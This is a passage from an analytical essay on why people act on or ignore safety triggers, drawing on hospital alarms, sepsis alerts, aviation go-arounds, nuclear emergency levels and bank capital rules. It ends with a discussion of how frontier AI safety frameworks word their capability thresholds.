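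These figures measure the alarms' reliability but not nurses' responses. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) measured both, using 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. About 87% of alarms about patients' conditions needed no action in intensive care, and 99% needed none on an ordinary ward. The researchers timed how long nurses took to reach or look in on a patient when a potentially critical alarm went off with no staff in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the patient had had in the previous two hours.

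| Alarms needing no action | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, observed median | Ward, time until nurses had answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The statistical model suggests that responses slow steadily as alarms increase, but the observed times on the ward fit that pattern less neatly. The median response was fastest for the patients with the most alarms, but the slow responses were much slower, with a quarter of those patients' alarms going unanswered for nearly an hour or more. Nurses seem to have answered some alarms promptly and left others for a very long time, rather than responding more slowly to all of them.

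The study was too small to adjust for workload, so nurses may have been slow because they were busy. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises a larger study, led by Bonafide, that adjusted for several such factors. It covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. In this study, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

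Response time did vary with other factors. Nurses took a median of 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They responded faster if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention (5.5 minutes, against 10.7 if not) and if they had only one patient (3.5 minutes, against 10.6 for nurses with more than two). Nurses with less than a year's experience took 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses took 8.8. New nurses may not yet have learned how rarely an alarm matters, or years of alarms may have made experienced nurses less responsive.

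### Drug alerts that prescribers dismiss

Prescribing software displays an alert when, for example, a doctor orders a drug that the patient is allergic to or that reacts badly with another. These alerts also have concrete triggers, yet prescribers dismiss most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Prescribers' common reasons were that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

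Many of these overrides were sensible. Where reviewers checked them against guidelines and patients' records, they judged anywhere from 29% to 100% appropriate, so an action rate can be misleading. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that prescribers at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions. Reviewers also examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most, and considered 68% of them appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, and every acceptance was right, prescribers made a defensible choice about 81% of the time.

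The remaining 19% included inappropriate overrides that put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

### When the trigger is a model's score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Staff can't check this score by adding up points, as they can with NEWS2.

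The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used sepsis prediction models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested its second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The cut-off at each health system was set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis.

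But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can have many high scores. When the researchers counted individual high scores instead of patients, sepsis followed within four hours in only 2% to 4% of cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar result with this model, with a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure is closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score produces an alert. Silencing the alerts for some hours after each one would help.

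The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, on a scale of 0 to 100, whereas a pulse of 145 is the same measurement everywhere. A hospital that used another's cut-off could miss far more patients than it expected or overload its staff with alerts.

Staff may stop responding to almost all alerts like these. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The figure seems to come from Yale's health system, where the model produced more than 140,000 alerts in ten months, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. AgileMD, which promotes a rival score called eCART, contrasts the 13% with a figure for eCART, where nurses completed the required screening for over 90% of patients with raised scores. But the eCART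 figure counts patients rather than alerts, which makes staff look much more responsive, as it did in Adelaide.

TREWS, a machine learning system at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, did far better than 13%. It flagged 31,591 hospital visits over two years. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* that a doctor or other senior clinician recorded a judgement about whether the patient had sepsis in 89% of cases, and within three hours in 73%. They cite response rates of 6% to 45% for other systems.

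Greater accuracy doesn't explain all of this. About 25% of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis, roughly the same as at the best of the four health systems that used the new Epic model. Responding to TREWS was easy, though, because clinicians only had to open the alert and record an opinion. They confirmed sepsis in just 38% of the cases they evaluated. They were still less likely to respond in time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

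Unreliable alerts can still be worth having. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had sepsis alerts, although other improvements that hospitals made at the same time may explain some of the difference.

### Whether an explanation helps

If people distrust a bare score, an obvious remedy is to tell them what triggered it. In the first children's hospital study, the monitor in the room displayed the exact problem, but the text message to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse outside the room therefore received a vague alert even though the trigger was concrete.

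Drug alerts show that naming the cause isn't enough. They typically identify the drug and the problem, and prescribers still override most of them.

The clinicians who used TREWS didn't much want its reasoning explained either. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one hospital for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. None fully understood how the model worked, and they didn't think an explanation of its calculations for a particular patient would change their decisions. They trusted it because colleagues recommended it, they had read about its testing, and they had seen it work.

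Clinicians wanted something they could check for themselves at the bedside. After early feedback from staff, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before it alerted anyone, and the researchers think this probably increased trust. In the larger study of TREWS, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who did have sepsis if key symptoms were missing. People may therefore be more likely to act on a score backed by an observation they can verify than on one that comes with an explanation of how the software calculated it.

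But a predictive score is meant to warn people before visible signs appear, so waiting for those signs loses part of its benefit. The clinicians suggested that they might act earlier if they had evidence from trials, or if they saw patients whose alerts they had dismissed turn out to have sepsis. A hospital could easily tell staff what happened to those patients.

Stating what to do may also help. *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection and Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (2026), a review, cites studies in which clinicians were more likely to adopt systems that gave recommendations in line with guidelines than systems that showed only a probability. Designers of sepsis alerts often leave the response vague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) reports that the research is inconsistent about who should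 get an alert and what threshold should prompt escalation.

All this evidence is indirect, because the systems differ in much more than what their alerts display. Adding information can also backfire if it adds interruptions. *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which nurses received short lessons on sepsis through disruptive alerts in the electronic record. The lessons addressed real gaps in the nurses' knowledge, but care didn't improve.

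### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

If too many alarms cause slow responses, removing some should speed nurses up. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* describes a pilot project that changed the default monitor settings in an intensive care unit and gave nurses some training. Targeted alarms fell by 24%, but nurses' attitudes, alarm fatigue and alarm practices didn't improve.

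A cut of 24% may be too small to notice. In the San Francisco units it would have meant an audible alarm every ten minutes instead of every eight. Even if every alarm removed had been false, the PPV of the heart rhythm alarms there would have risen only from 11% to about 15%. Someone who matched their responses to the PPV would hardly change their behaviour, and might take weeks to notice that the alarms had improved.

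The easiest way to make larger cuts in the number of alarms is to widen the limits that trigger them, but *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* warns that this makes alarms less sensitive to changes in a patient's condition, and that hospitals have done it without follow-up data on safety. Adjusting the limits to each patient, as doctors did in Adelaide, is more selective.

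Two other projects tried to improve responses directly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses who received a manual on managing alarms responded effectively to 47% of alarms, up from 39%. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* reports a bigger change from a smartwatch that helped nurses sort alarms. Their median response time for alarms that needed action fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. The time they took to check alarms that needed no action also fell, from 3.6 minutes to 1.6, so the watch seems to have helped mainly by making every check easier.

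### Fatigue or good judgement

Researchers often treat alarm fatigue as a condition that nurses have to varying degrees, and measure it with a questionnaire. In *The Effect of Alarm Fatigue on the Tendency to Make Medical Errors* (2025), surgical intensive care nurses had an average score of 16.4, which counted as moderate. Bonafide and colleagues explain their 2017 results differently. They suggest that nurses quickly and intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to mean that a child's life is in danger, and respond accordingly.

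The two accounts predict different things. If fatigue is a state of mind, a flood of useless alarms should slow responses to every alarm, including the reliable ones. If nurses are judging probabilities, they should ignore the useless kinds and still run to the others. The 1.2-minute response to lethal rhythm alarms, on wards where 99.6% of alarms needed no action, fits the second account better. So does the way clinicians used TREWS. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis and, going by the study's totals, about 25% of those for patients who didn't. (Part of that gap may be circular, since a doctor who suspects sepsis orders the tests and drugs that later help to classify the patient as having had it.)

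The best evidence that people also dismiss alerts for less rational reasons comes from a study by Nanji and colleagues, one of the drug alert studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Prescribers who weighed each alert on its merits should have overridden far fewer of the kidney alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss the true alerts among the false ones.

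Both accounts are probably partly right. People can tell an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm from a routine one because it is rare and everybody knows what it means, but they may stop distinguishing between alerts that look alike and all require a click. The low response to Adelaide's frequent lowest-tier triggers fits either account.

How to write a trigger depends on which account is closer to the truth. If fatigue spreads from one alarm to another, an organisation needs to limit the total number, and even a well-designed new trigger can weaken the response to existing ones. If people judge each trigger on its own record, adding a reliable one does little harm, and the priority is to fix or remove the least reliable ones. The organisation would also need to tell staff each trigger's record, because few people see enough true alarms to work it out themselves. A manager at an AI company may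 see too few capability triggers to get tired of them, but might still hesitate to act on one for fear of raising a false alarm.

Under either account, it makes sense to require a check that takes little effort first, and the more demanding response only if the check confirms the problem. For example, the alarm with a PPV of 8% fires 1,080 times. If a nurse follows each firing with a second test that is also 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and whose errors are unrelated to the first's, the second test confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and 99 of the 990 false ones. The emergency team then gets 180 calls instead of 1,080, and 45% of them are for patients in danger, but the second test misses 9 cases that the alarm caught.

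## Fixed triggers in aviation, nuclear power and banking

Nurses look after several patients at once, which may be one reason they don't act on so many triggers. An airline crew coming in to land has only one aircraft to watch, with two trained people, a short list of numerical limits and a recorder that logs the flight, but crews ignore the trigger to abort a landing nearly every time it occurs. Nuclear plants and American banks also have numerical triggers, but theirs are backed by federal law, and the people responsible seem to follow them far more often.

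### Landings that crews should have aborted

In a stabilised approach, the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, ready to land, by a set height. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, lists typical limits. The speed can be up to 5 knots below the reference landing speed or 10 to 20 knots above it, the descent can be no faster than 1,000 feet a minute, and the wheels and flaps must be in position. The aircraft has to meet these limits by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. If it doesn't, airlines typically require the crew to abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around.

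Crews rarely abort unstable approaches. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, cite studies in which 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and crews aborted only about 3% of those. At the 4% rate, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, and crews would abort about 12 of them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022), from a partnership of American government and industry, found the same 3% in data from 2015 to 2018. Crews aborted 16% of the "egregiously" unstable approaches, still well below the 27% of triggers that led to a call in PRONTO, the Australian ward trial.

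The 3% figure depends on which approaches count as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft breaks a single limit, but one definition the US aviation regulator uses for flight data counts an approach as unstable only if it breaks more than two. That definition leaves out the mildest cases, which crews presumably abort even less often. On the other hand, the 3% figure doesn't distinguish crews who fixed the problem at 400 feet from crews who were still too fast at touchdown.

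Britain's aviation regulator found that an adverse event, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach, according to AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026). Estimates of the share of approach and landing accidents that involve an unstable approach range from two thirds, in the Flight Safety Foundation's historical data, to 26% for 2016 to 2020, in *Examining Unstable Approaches* by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

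Blajev and Curtis also estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but this figure is doubtful. They multiply 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83%, which their summary gives as the share of runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) that a go-around could have avoided. Runway excursions made up only a third of all accidents. If the 83% applies only to them, the estimate falls to about 27%, which is still a large share.

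Going around can also be dangerous. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Because most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, a pilot who continues may be making the same sort of judgement as a nurse who ignores an alarm that is usually false.

### What the pilots said

To find out why crews continue, the Foundation commissioned an online survey, which 2,340 pilots worldwide completed. About half had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall either their last go-around or their last unstable landing. The table shows their average ratings out of 6.

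| Statement or feeling | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Anticipated a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Agreed with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Felt confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right | 5.74 | 3.51 |

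Fear of the company and lack of confidence don't seem to explain the landings from unstable approaches, because pilots who landed and pilots who went around rated both nearly the same. The groups differed much more in how dangerous they thought the approach was. Pilots who landed had apparently asked whether they could manage the approach instead of whether it was outside the limits, and many later thought they had judged badly.

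The random assignment is of limited help because it determined which event pilots recalled, not what they did at the time. Pilots who recalled a go-around reported wind shear more often (20% against 13%) and clear conditions less often (73% against 85%), so some of those approaches were probably more dangerous. Pilots also knew how each event had ended, which could have affected their memory of the risk.

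Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots find the criteria unrealistic. The pilots' ratings were less negative than this conclusion suggests, since even those who recalled an unstable landing agreed with their company's policy slightly more than they disagreed. But elsewhere in the survey, pilots chose personal limits looser than the official ones. They thought they could correct excess speed or a fast descent down to about 500 feet, and lower in some conditions.

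In 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California. According to AIN (2017), the captain told investigators that the aircraft was clearly too fast at 500 feet and that the procedures required a go-around, but couldn't explain why the crew hadn't performed one. Vague wording can't account for cases like this, because the captain noticed and understood the trigger but didn't act on it.

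The trigger is still somewhat ambiguous. Pilots can have as many as eight limits to track in a moving aircraft, and the Foundation's proposed guidelines excuse momentary overshoots in rough air but not sustained ones. A pilot who wants to land can therefore treat a breach as momentary. This probably explains some of the borderline cases, but not the 84% of egregiously unstable approaches that crews continued.

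Colleagues and managers make it easy to continue an unstable approach. Among pilots who went around, 56% remembered a crew member prompting them to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. About half of the pilots said their company reprimanded people for unstable landings. Managers often didn't know how common the problem was. The 54 managers who estimated their airline's compliance put it at 34% on average, more than ten times the industry rate. Although 91% of the companies in the survey had a programme for analysing flight data, many of these programmes alert managers only when a flight breaks more than one limit.

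The managers' survey had only 128 usable responses. These may have come from the more conscientious airlines, in which case ignorance is even more common elsewhere. Curtis worked for the Presage Group, the consultancy that ran both surveys. The firm has also helped airlines change their procedures, so Curtis had some interest in finding a problem that better procedures could solve.

### Moving the line

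If pilots ignore a limit because they think it is too cautious, an airline can relax it to one they respect. Blajev and Curtis propose keeping the checks at 1,000 and 500 feet as goals, but requiring a go-around only if the aircraft is still unstable at 300 feet. They calculate that 300 feet is high enough to go around even if the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. The engines can take 8 seconds to deliver enough power to climb, and the aircraft would descend 200 feet in that time (1,500 ÷ 60 × 8).

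Campbell, Zaal and colleagues tested lower decision heights in flight simulators. In their first two experiments, airline crews had to land from whatever position they were given, so that the researchers could see which unstable approaches led to poor touchdowns. Across all three experiments, touchdowns changed little when the decision height fell from 500 feet to 300, but differed significantly at 100. These results support 300 feet as a safe limit, but call for some caution because the crews had no passengers or schedule to worry about. They don't show whether pilots would obey the new limit more often than the old one.

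Air Canada introduced a similar system around the start of the pandemic, with a target of being stable at 500 feet and a firm limit at 200. Its slide presentation, *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, reports a 74% fall in unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing, but the rates on the same slide fell by 67%, from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36 later. It is unclear from the slides whether the later figure counts approaches against the old limit or the new one. If it uses the new one, some of the improvement comes from the changed definition, as it does when a hospital modifies triggers that nurses ignore.

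A second result on the slides clearly comes from moving a limit. At Air Canada, 153 landings touched down more than 3,000 feet along the runway, but only 2 went beyond the airline's new limit, which can be as far as 4,000 feet. The airline describes this as a 99% reduction in exposure to go-arounds. The new limit may well be sensible if the runways were long enough, but pilots needn't have flown any differently to produce that reduction.

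Other figures suggest that they did fly better. The rate of aircraft coming in too high between 1,000 and 200 feet fell from 1.65 to 0.37, and the rate of landing too fast fell from 1.58 to 0.31. A new go-around limit shouldn't change how the airline counts either of these. However, lighter air traffic during the pandemic may have helped, since late clearances or poor routing by air traffic control featured in about 40% of the events that pilots recalled in the Foundation's survey.

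At Porter Airlines, another Canadian carrier, the pilot monitoring the approach used to check silently at 500 feet and speak only to call "go around". Gronlund, in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, describes a new procedure in which that pilot must either say "stable" or name the problem, at 500 feet and again at 100. This makes silence a warning, whereas before it could mean that all was well, that the pilot hadn't noticed a problem, or that a junior pilot didn't dare to challenge the captain.

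Go-arounds at Porter more than doubled, from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights, but the airline also adopted a no-fault policy for go-arounds, so the spoken calls may not explain the whole increase. The figure also doesn't show what share of unstable approaches crews aborted. If 40 of every 1,000 approaches at Porter were unstable at 500 feet, as in the wider industry, 1.73 go-arounds would equal only about 4% of those unstable approaches. Many of the others may have become stable before 100 feet.

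Some operators have chosen higher limits. The Australian airline Alliance set its limit at 1,000 feet for most approaches after one of its crews continued an unstable approach into Darwin, according to *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*, a report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB. Investigators considered another operator's decision height too low. The ATSB's *Stabilised approach decision height* records that the operator, Wave Air, raised it to 300 feet for visual approaches and 500 feet for flights on instruments. A higher limit gives crews more time to act, but pilots may not use that time if they think the limit is needlessly strict.

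### Acting before the diagnosis

In March 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, acted on a concrete reading that misled them. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping from the reactor, but one gauge suggested there was plenty of water. So the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Most emergency procedures at the time covered a single type of accident, so operators had to work out what had gone wrong before they could find the right instructions. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had plants reorganise their procedures around symptoms. For example, if the cooling water comes too close to boiling, operators keep the emergency cooling on, whether a valve is stuck or a pipe is broken, and can look for the cause later.

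The old gauge was just as concrete as the new symptoms. But the new symptoms revealed the danger whatever its cause, so operators could act without a diagnosis. A trigger can fail to reveal the danger even if everyone obeys it.

Nuclear plants use the same approach to decide when to declare an emergency. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the industry's trade body, NEI, explains that an emergency action level is a reading or event, chosen in advance, that puts the plant in one of four emergency classes. NRC regulations define the classes, which run from an unusual event through an alert and a site area emergency to a general emergency. At a typical plant, losing all AC power to the safety systems for 15 minutes means a site area emergency. Some levels work more like a score, based on how many of the three barriers around the radioactive material have failed. Every class also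 has a catch-all level that lets the person in charge declare an emergency on judgement alone.

Nuclear plant staff have 15 minutes to classify an event once readings show that it has reached an emergency level. After declaring the emergency, they have another 15 minutes to notify the authorities outside the plant, a step that NRC inspectors check during exercises.

Staff do miss these deadlines. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness* reports that in 2004, workers at the Perry plant in Ohio spent 2 hours and 40 minutes on a radiation assessment that should have taken 15 minutes. In a 2006 drill at Surry in Virginia, the manager in charge chose the wrong emergency class. The group is an advocacy organization and picked these cases to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common failures are.

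The NRC also tracks the share of classifications, notifications and recommendations to protect the public that each plant gets right and on time. A plant that falls below 90% over two years faces extra oversight. This figure measures something different from the airlines' go-around rate, which would not meet that standard. Most of the nuclear figure comes from drills, in which staff know that inspectors are watching and that an emergency is coming, whereas a pilot on an ordinary flight expects to land.

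### Banks that met the ratio until they failed

During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system that requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls too low. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the deposit insurance fund.

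On the simplest measure, a bank is well capitalised if its capital is at least 5% of its assets, and undercapitalised below 4%. The law also uses ratios that give riskier assets more weight. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. At 2% or less it is critically undercapitalised, and regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document why another course would be better.

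Regulators mostly did what the law required in the financial crisis that began in 2008. The inspectors general of three federal agencies concluded in 2011 that regulators had applied the capital rules appropriately and closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. Losses were still heavy, and the Government Accountability Office found that year that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. These losses were similar, as a share of assets, to those from failed banks that had never been through the process.

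The main problem was that capital ratios fall late, usually after trouble has shown up in a bank's loans, earnings or management. For example, a bank might have $100 million in assets and $6 million in capital, but borrowers who will never repay $5 million of their loans. If the bank has recognised only $1 million of that loss, its ratio is 5 ÷ 99, or just over 5%, and it counts as well capitalised. If it recognised the whole loss, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 95, or about 1%, low enough for regulators to close it.

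Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023. Its bonds had lost much of their value as interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital, so no capital trigger fired for regulators to act on or ignore.

The 1991 law also allowed regulators to act on broader standards of safety and soundness, such as whether a bank managed its loans properly. These could have caught problems sooner, but the inspectors general found that regulators made little use of them. This may be because the standards relied on judgement rather than numbers, but it may also be because regulators had more discretion over them than over the capital rules, which were mandatory. Regulators also had other enforcement powers, which they often used before a bank's capital ran low, though usually after its finances had begun to deteriorate.

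### Who makes sure that someone acts

| | Unstable approaches | Nuclear emergencies | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Airline sets the limits; captain has the final say | Federal rules require the scheme | Statute requires action |
| Burden of acting | Delay, fuel and a small risk | Public alarm and scrutiny | Owners may lose the bank |
| Rehearsal | Crews practise the manoeuvre | Regular drills of the whole decision | Little |
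| Outside inspection | Mostly the airline's own data | Federal inspectors; published results | Examiners, then reviews of costly failures |
| Timing | Under a minute before landing | Often before any release of radiation | Often after the damage |

Pilots follow their trigger for a go-around much less reliably than bank regulators follow theirs for closing a bank, even though a go-around is far less drastic, so the burden of acting doesn't explain the difference. However, regulators don't own the banks they close, whereas the crew that goes around has to deal with the delay. A safety policy that a company writes, applies and checks itself most resembles the airlines' arrangements.

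Legal force and inspection probably matter a great deal to whether a trigger is acted on. Federal regulations require a nuclear plant's emergency plans to include a standard emergency classification and action level scheme, according to the NRC's *RG 1.101*. Each plant must also practise with outside authorities at least every two years, and the NRC inspects these exercises and publishes the results. Pilots rehearse too, but the Commercial Aviation Safety Team saw a need for more practice at go-arounds from unexpected situations. Training that covers only the climb may give pilots no practice in deciding to abandon a landing.

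These industries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters most, so comparing airlines with each other is more useful. Blajev and Curtis heard off the record that most airlines tracking their compliance had rates of 3% to 5%, but that a couple approached 100%. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found that compliance varied most between airlines, though it couldn't explain why. Airlines' limits differ in detail, but differences in wording seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the off-the-record figures are right and use the same definition, more likely explanations are training, monitoring and what managers do after an unstable landing.

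None of these measures removes the trade-off between early warning and false alarms. From 500 feet, an aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet a minute has about 43 seconds until it lands. The trigger comes early enough to prevent an accident, but it also fires on many flights that would have landed safely, so pilots learn to discount it. Low capital is stronger evidence of trouble, but by the time it appears, it may be too late to save the bank. The Government Accountability Office suggested adding an earlier trigger, based for example on the quality of a bank's loans. That would also catch more banks that would have recovered anyway, and regulators might come to discount it as pilots discount the 500-foot limit.

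## How frontier AI safety frameworks word their triggers

Like bank regulators, AI developers must choose between early warning and firm evidence, but they have no ratio or gauge that shows how dangerous a model is. The leading companies publish their triggers in policies called frontier AI safety frameworks. Most of these triggers are levels assessed by judgment, including some that contain numbers.

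### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Training a standard language model takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion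 parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The developer can work this out before training starts, and an auditor with the same figures would get the same answer.

This is about as close as AI regulation comes to a pulse limit, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in ability if one developer has better data or methods. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The Act uses its threshold in roughly this way. A developer whose model crosses it takes on extra duties, but can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, also depends on compute thresholds set by law, while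 the company's main safety framework does not.

Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI version might forbid a model from raising the chance of a very damaging cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a threshold concerns what people care about, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk far too unreliable to base a launch decision on.

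One proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and finally works out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds the acceptable level. When a model is ready, the developer mostly compares its capabilities with the threshold and doesn't have to estimate the risk from scratch.

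In an invented example, a developer accepts at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model will lead to a catastrophic biological attack. It expects 20 people a year to try to misuse the model for this and its safeguards to stop 99% of them, so an average of 0.2 people a year get through. The model can therefore raise the chance of success by at most about 0.5 percentage points for anyone who gets through (0.001 ÷ 0.2). If 200 people tried, the limit would be 0.05 points. Nobody knows whether 20 or 200 is closer to the truth, and detecting even a half-point increase in an experiment would take more than a thousand novices in each group.

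The capability threshold is therefore only as reliable as the guesses behind it. But the developer makes those guesses before it has a finished model to sell, so it has less reason to prefer a convenient answer. Koessler and colleagues expect a fixed risk threshold to limit motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but warn that it could encourage artificially low risk estimates. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

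### Tripwires that nobody can see

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capability thresholds. They include the ability to advise a non-expert on chemical or biological weapons, to make professional persuasion far more effective per dollar, and to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. To qualify, a capability must create a real chance of catastrophe, such as a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, and the safeguards against it must be hard to put in place. If safeguards were easy to add, a developer could add them as soon as the danger seemed plausible and wouldn't need a trigger.

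Most of the other triggers, like the weapons example, are levels that someone has to judge. An engineer can't read off a screen, for example, that a model has "dramatically" accelerated research.

Karnofsky similarly complained that the thresholds in company frameworks of the time left a lot of room for interpretation. Google's framework, for example, covered a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. The vagueness did little harm while models were weak, because a model that failed easy questions about pathogens was below the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, people have to agree on what the threshold means before they can design a harder test.

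Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the model would need to pass the limit eval. If the model fails one of these tests, that is good evidence that it would fail the limit eval too, but a pass is only weak evidence that it would succeed.

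A model that does well on the limit eval itself might still be less useful to a criminal than to an amateur in a controlled test, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and act on that assumption.

A limit eval is much closer to an observation trigger than its tripwire is. People can see whether an amateur finishes the task, and a policy could require safeguards as soon as, say, 3 of 20 amateurs finish. However, limit evals are expensive, and by the time amateurs succeed, the model may have had the dangerous ability for months.

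### What the companies have written

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. This is the threshold in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

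Footnotes explain many of the terms. The weapons are ones that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The user is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The model has to let this team do what would require recruiting one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

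These details rule out some misreadings, but they don't specify anything observable. A direct test would mean letting teams try to build such weapons, so experts have to infer the answer from safer tasks. Two careful experts could read the same footnotes and results and still disagree.

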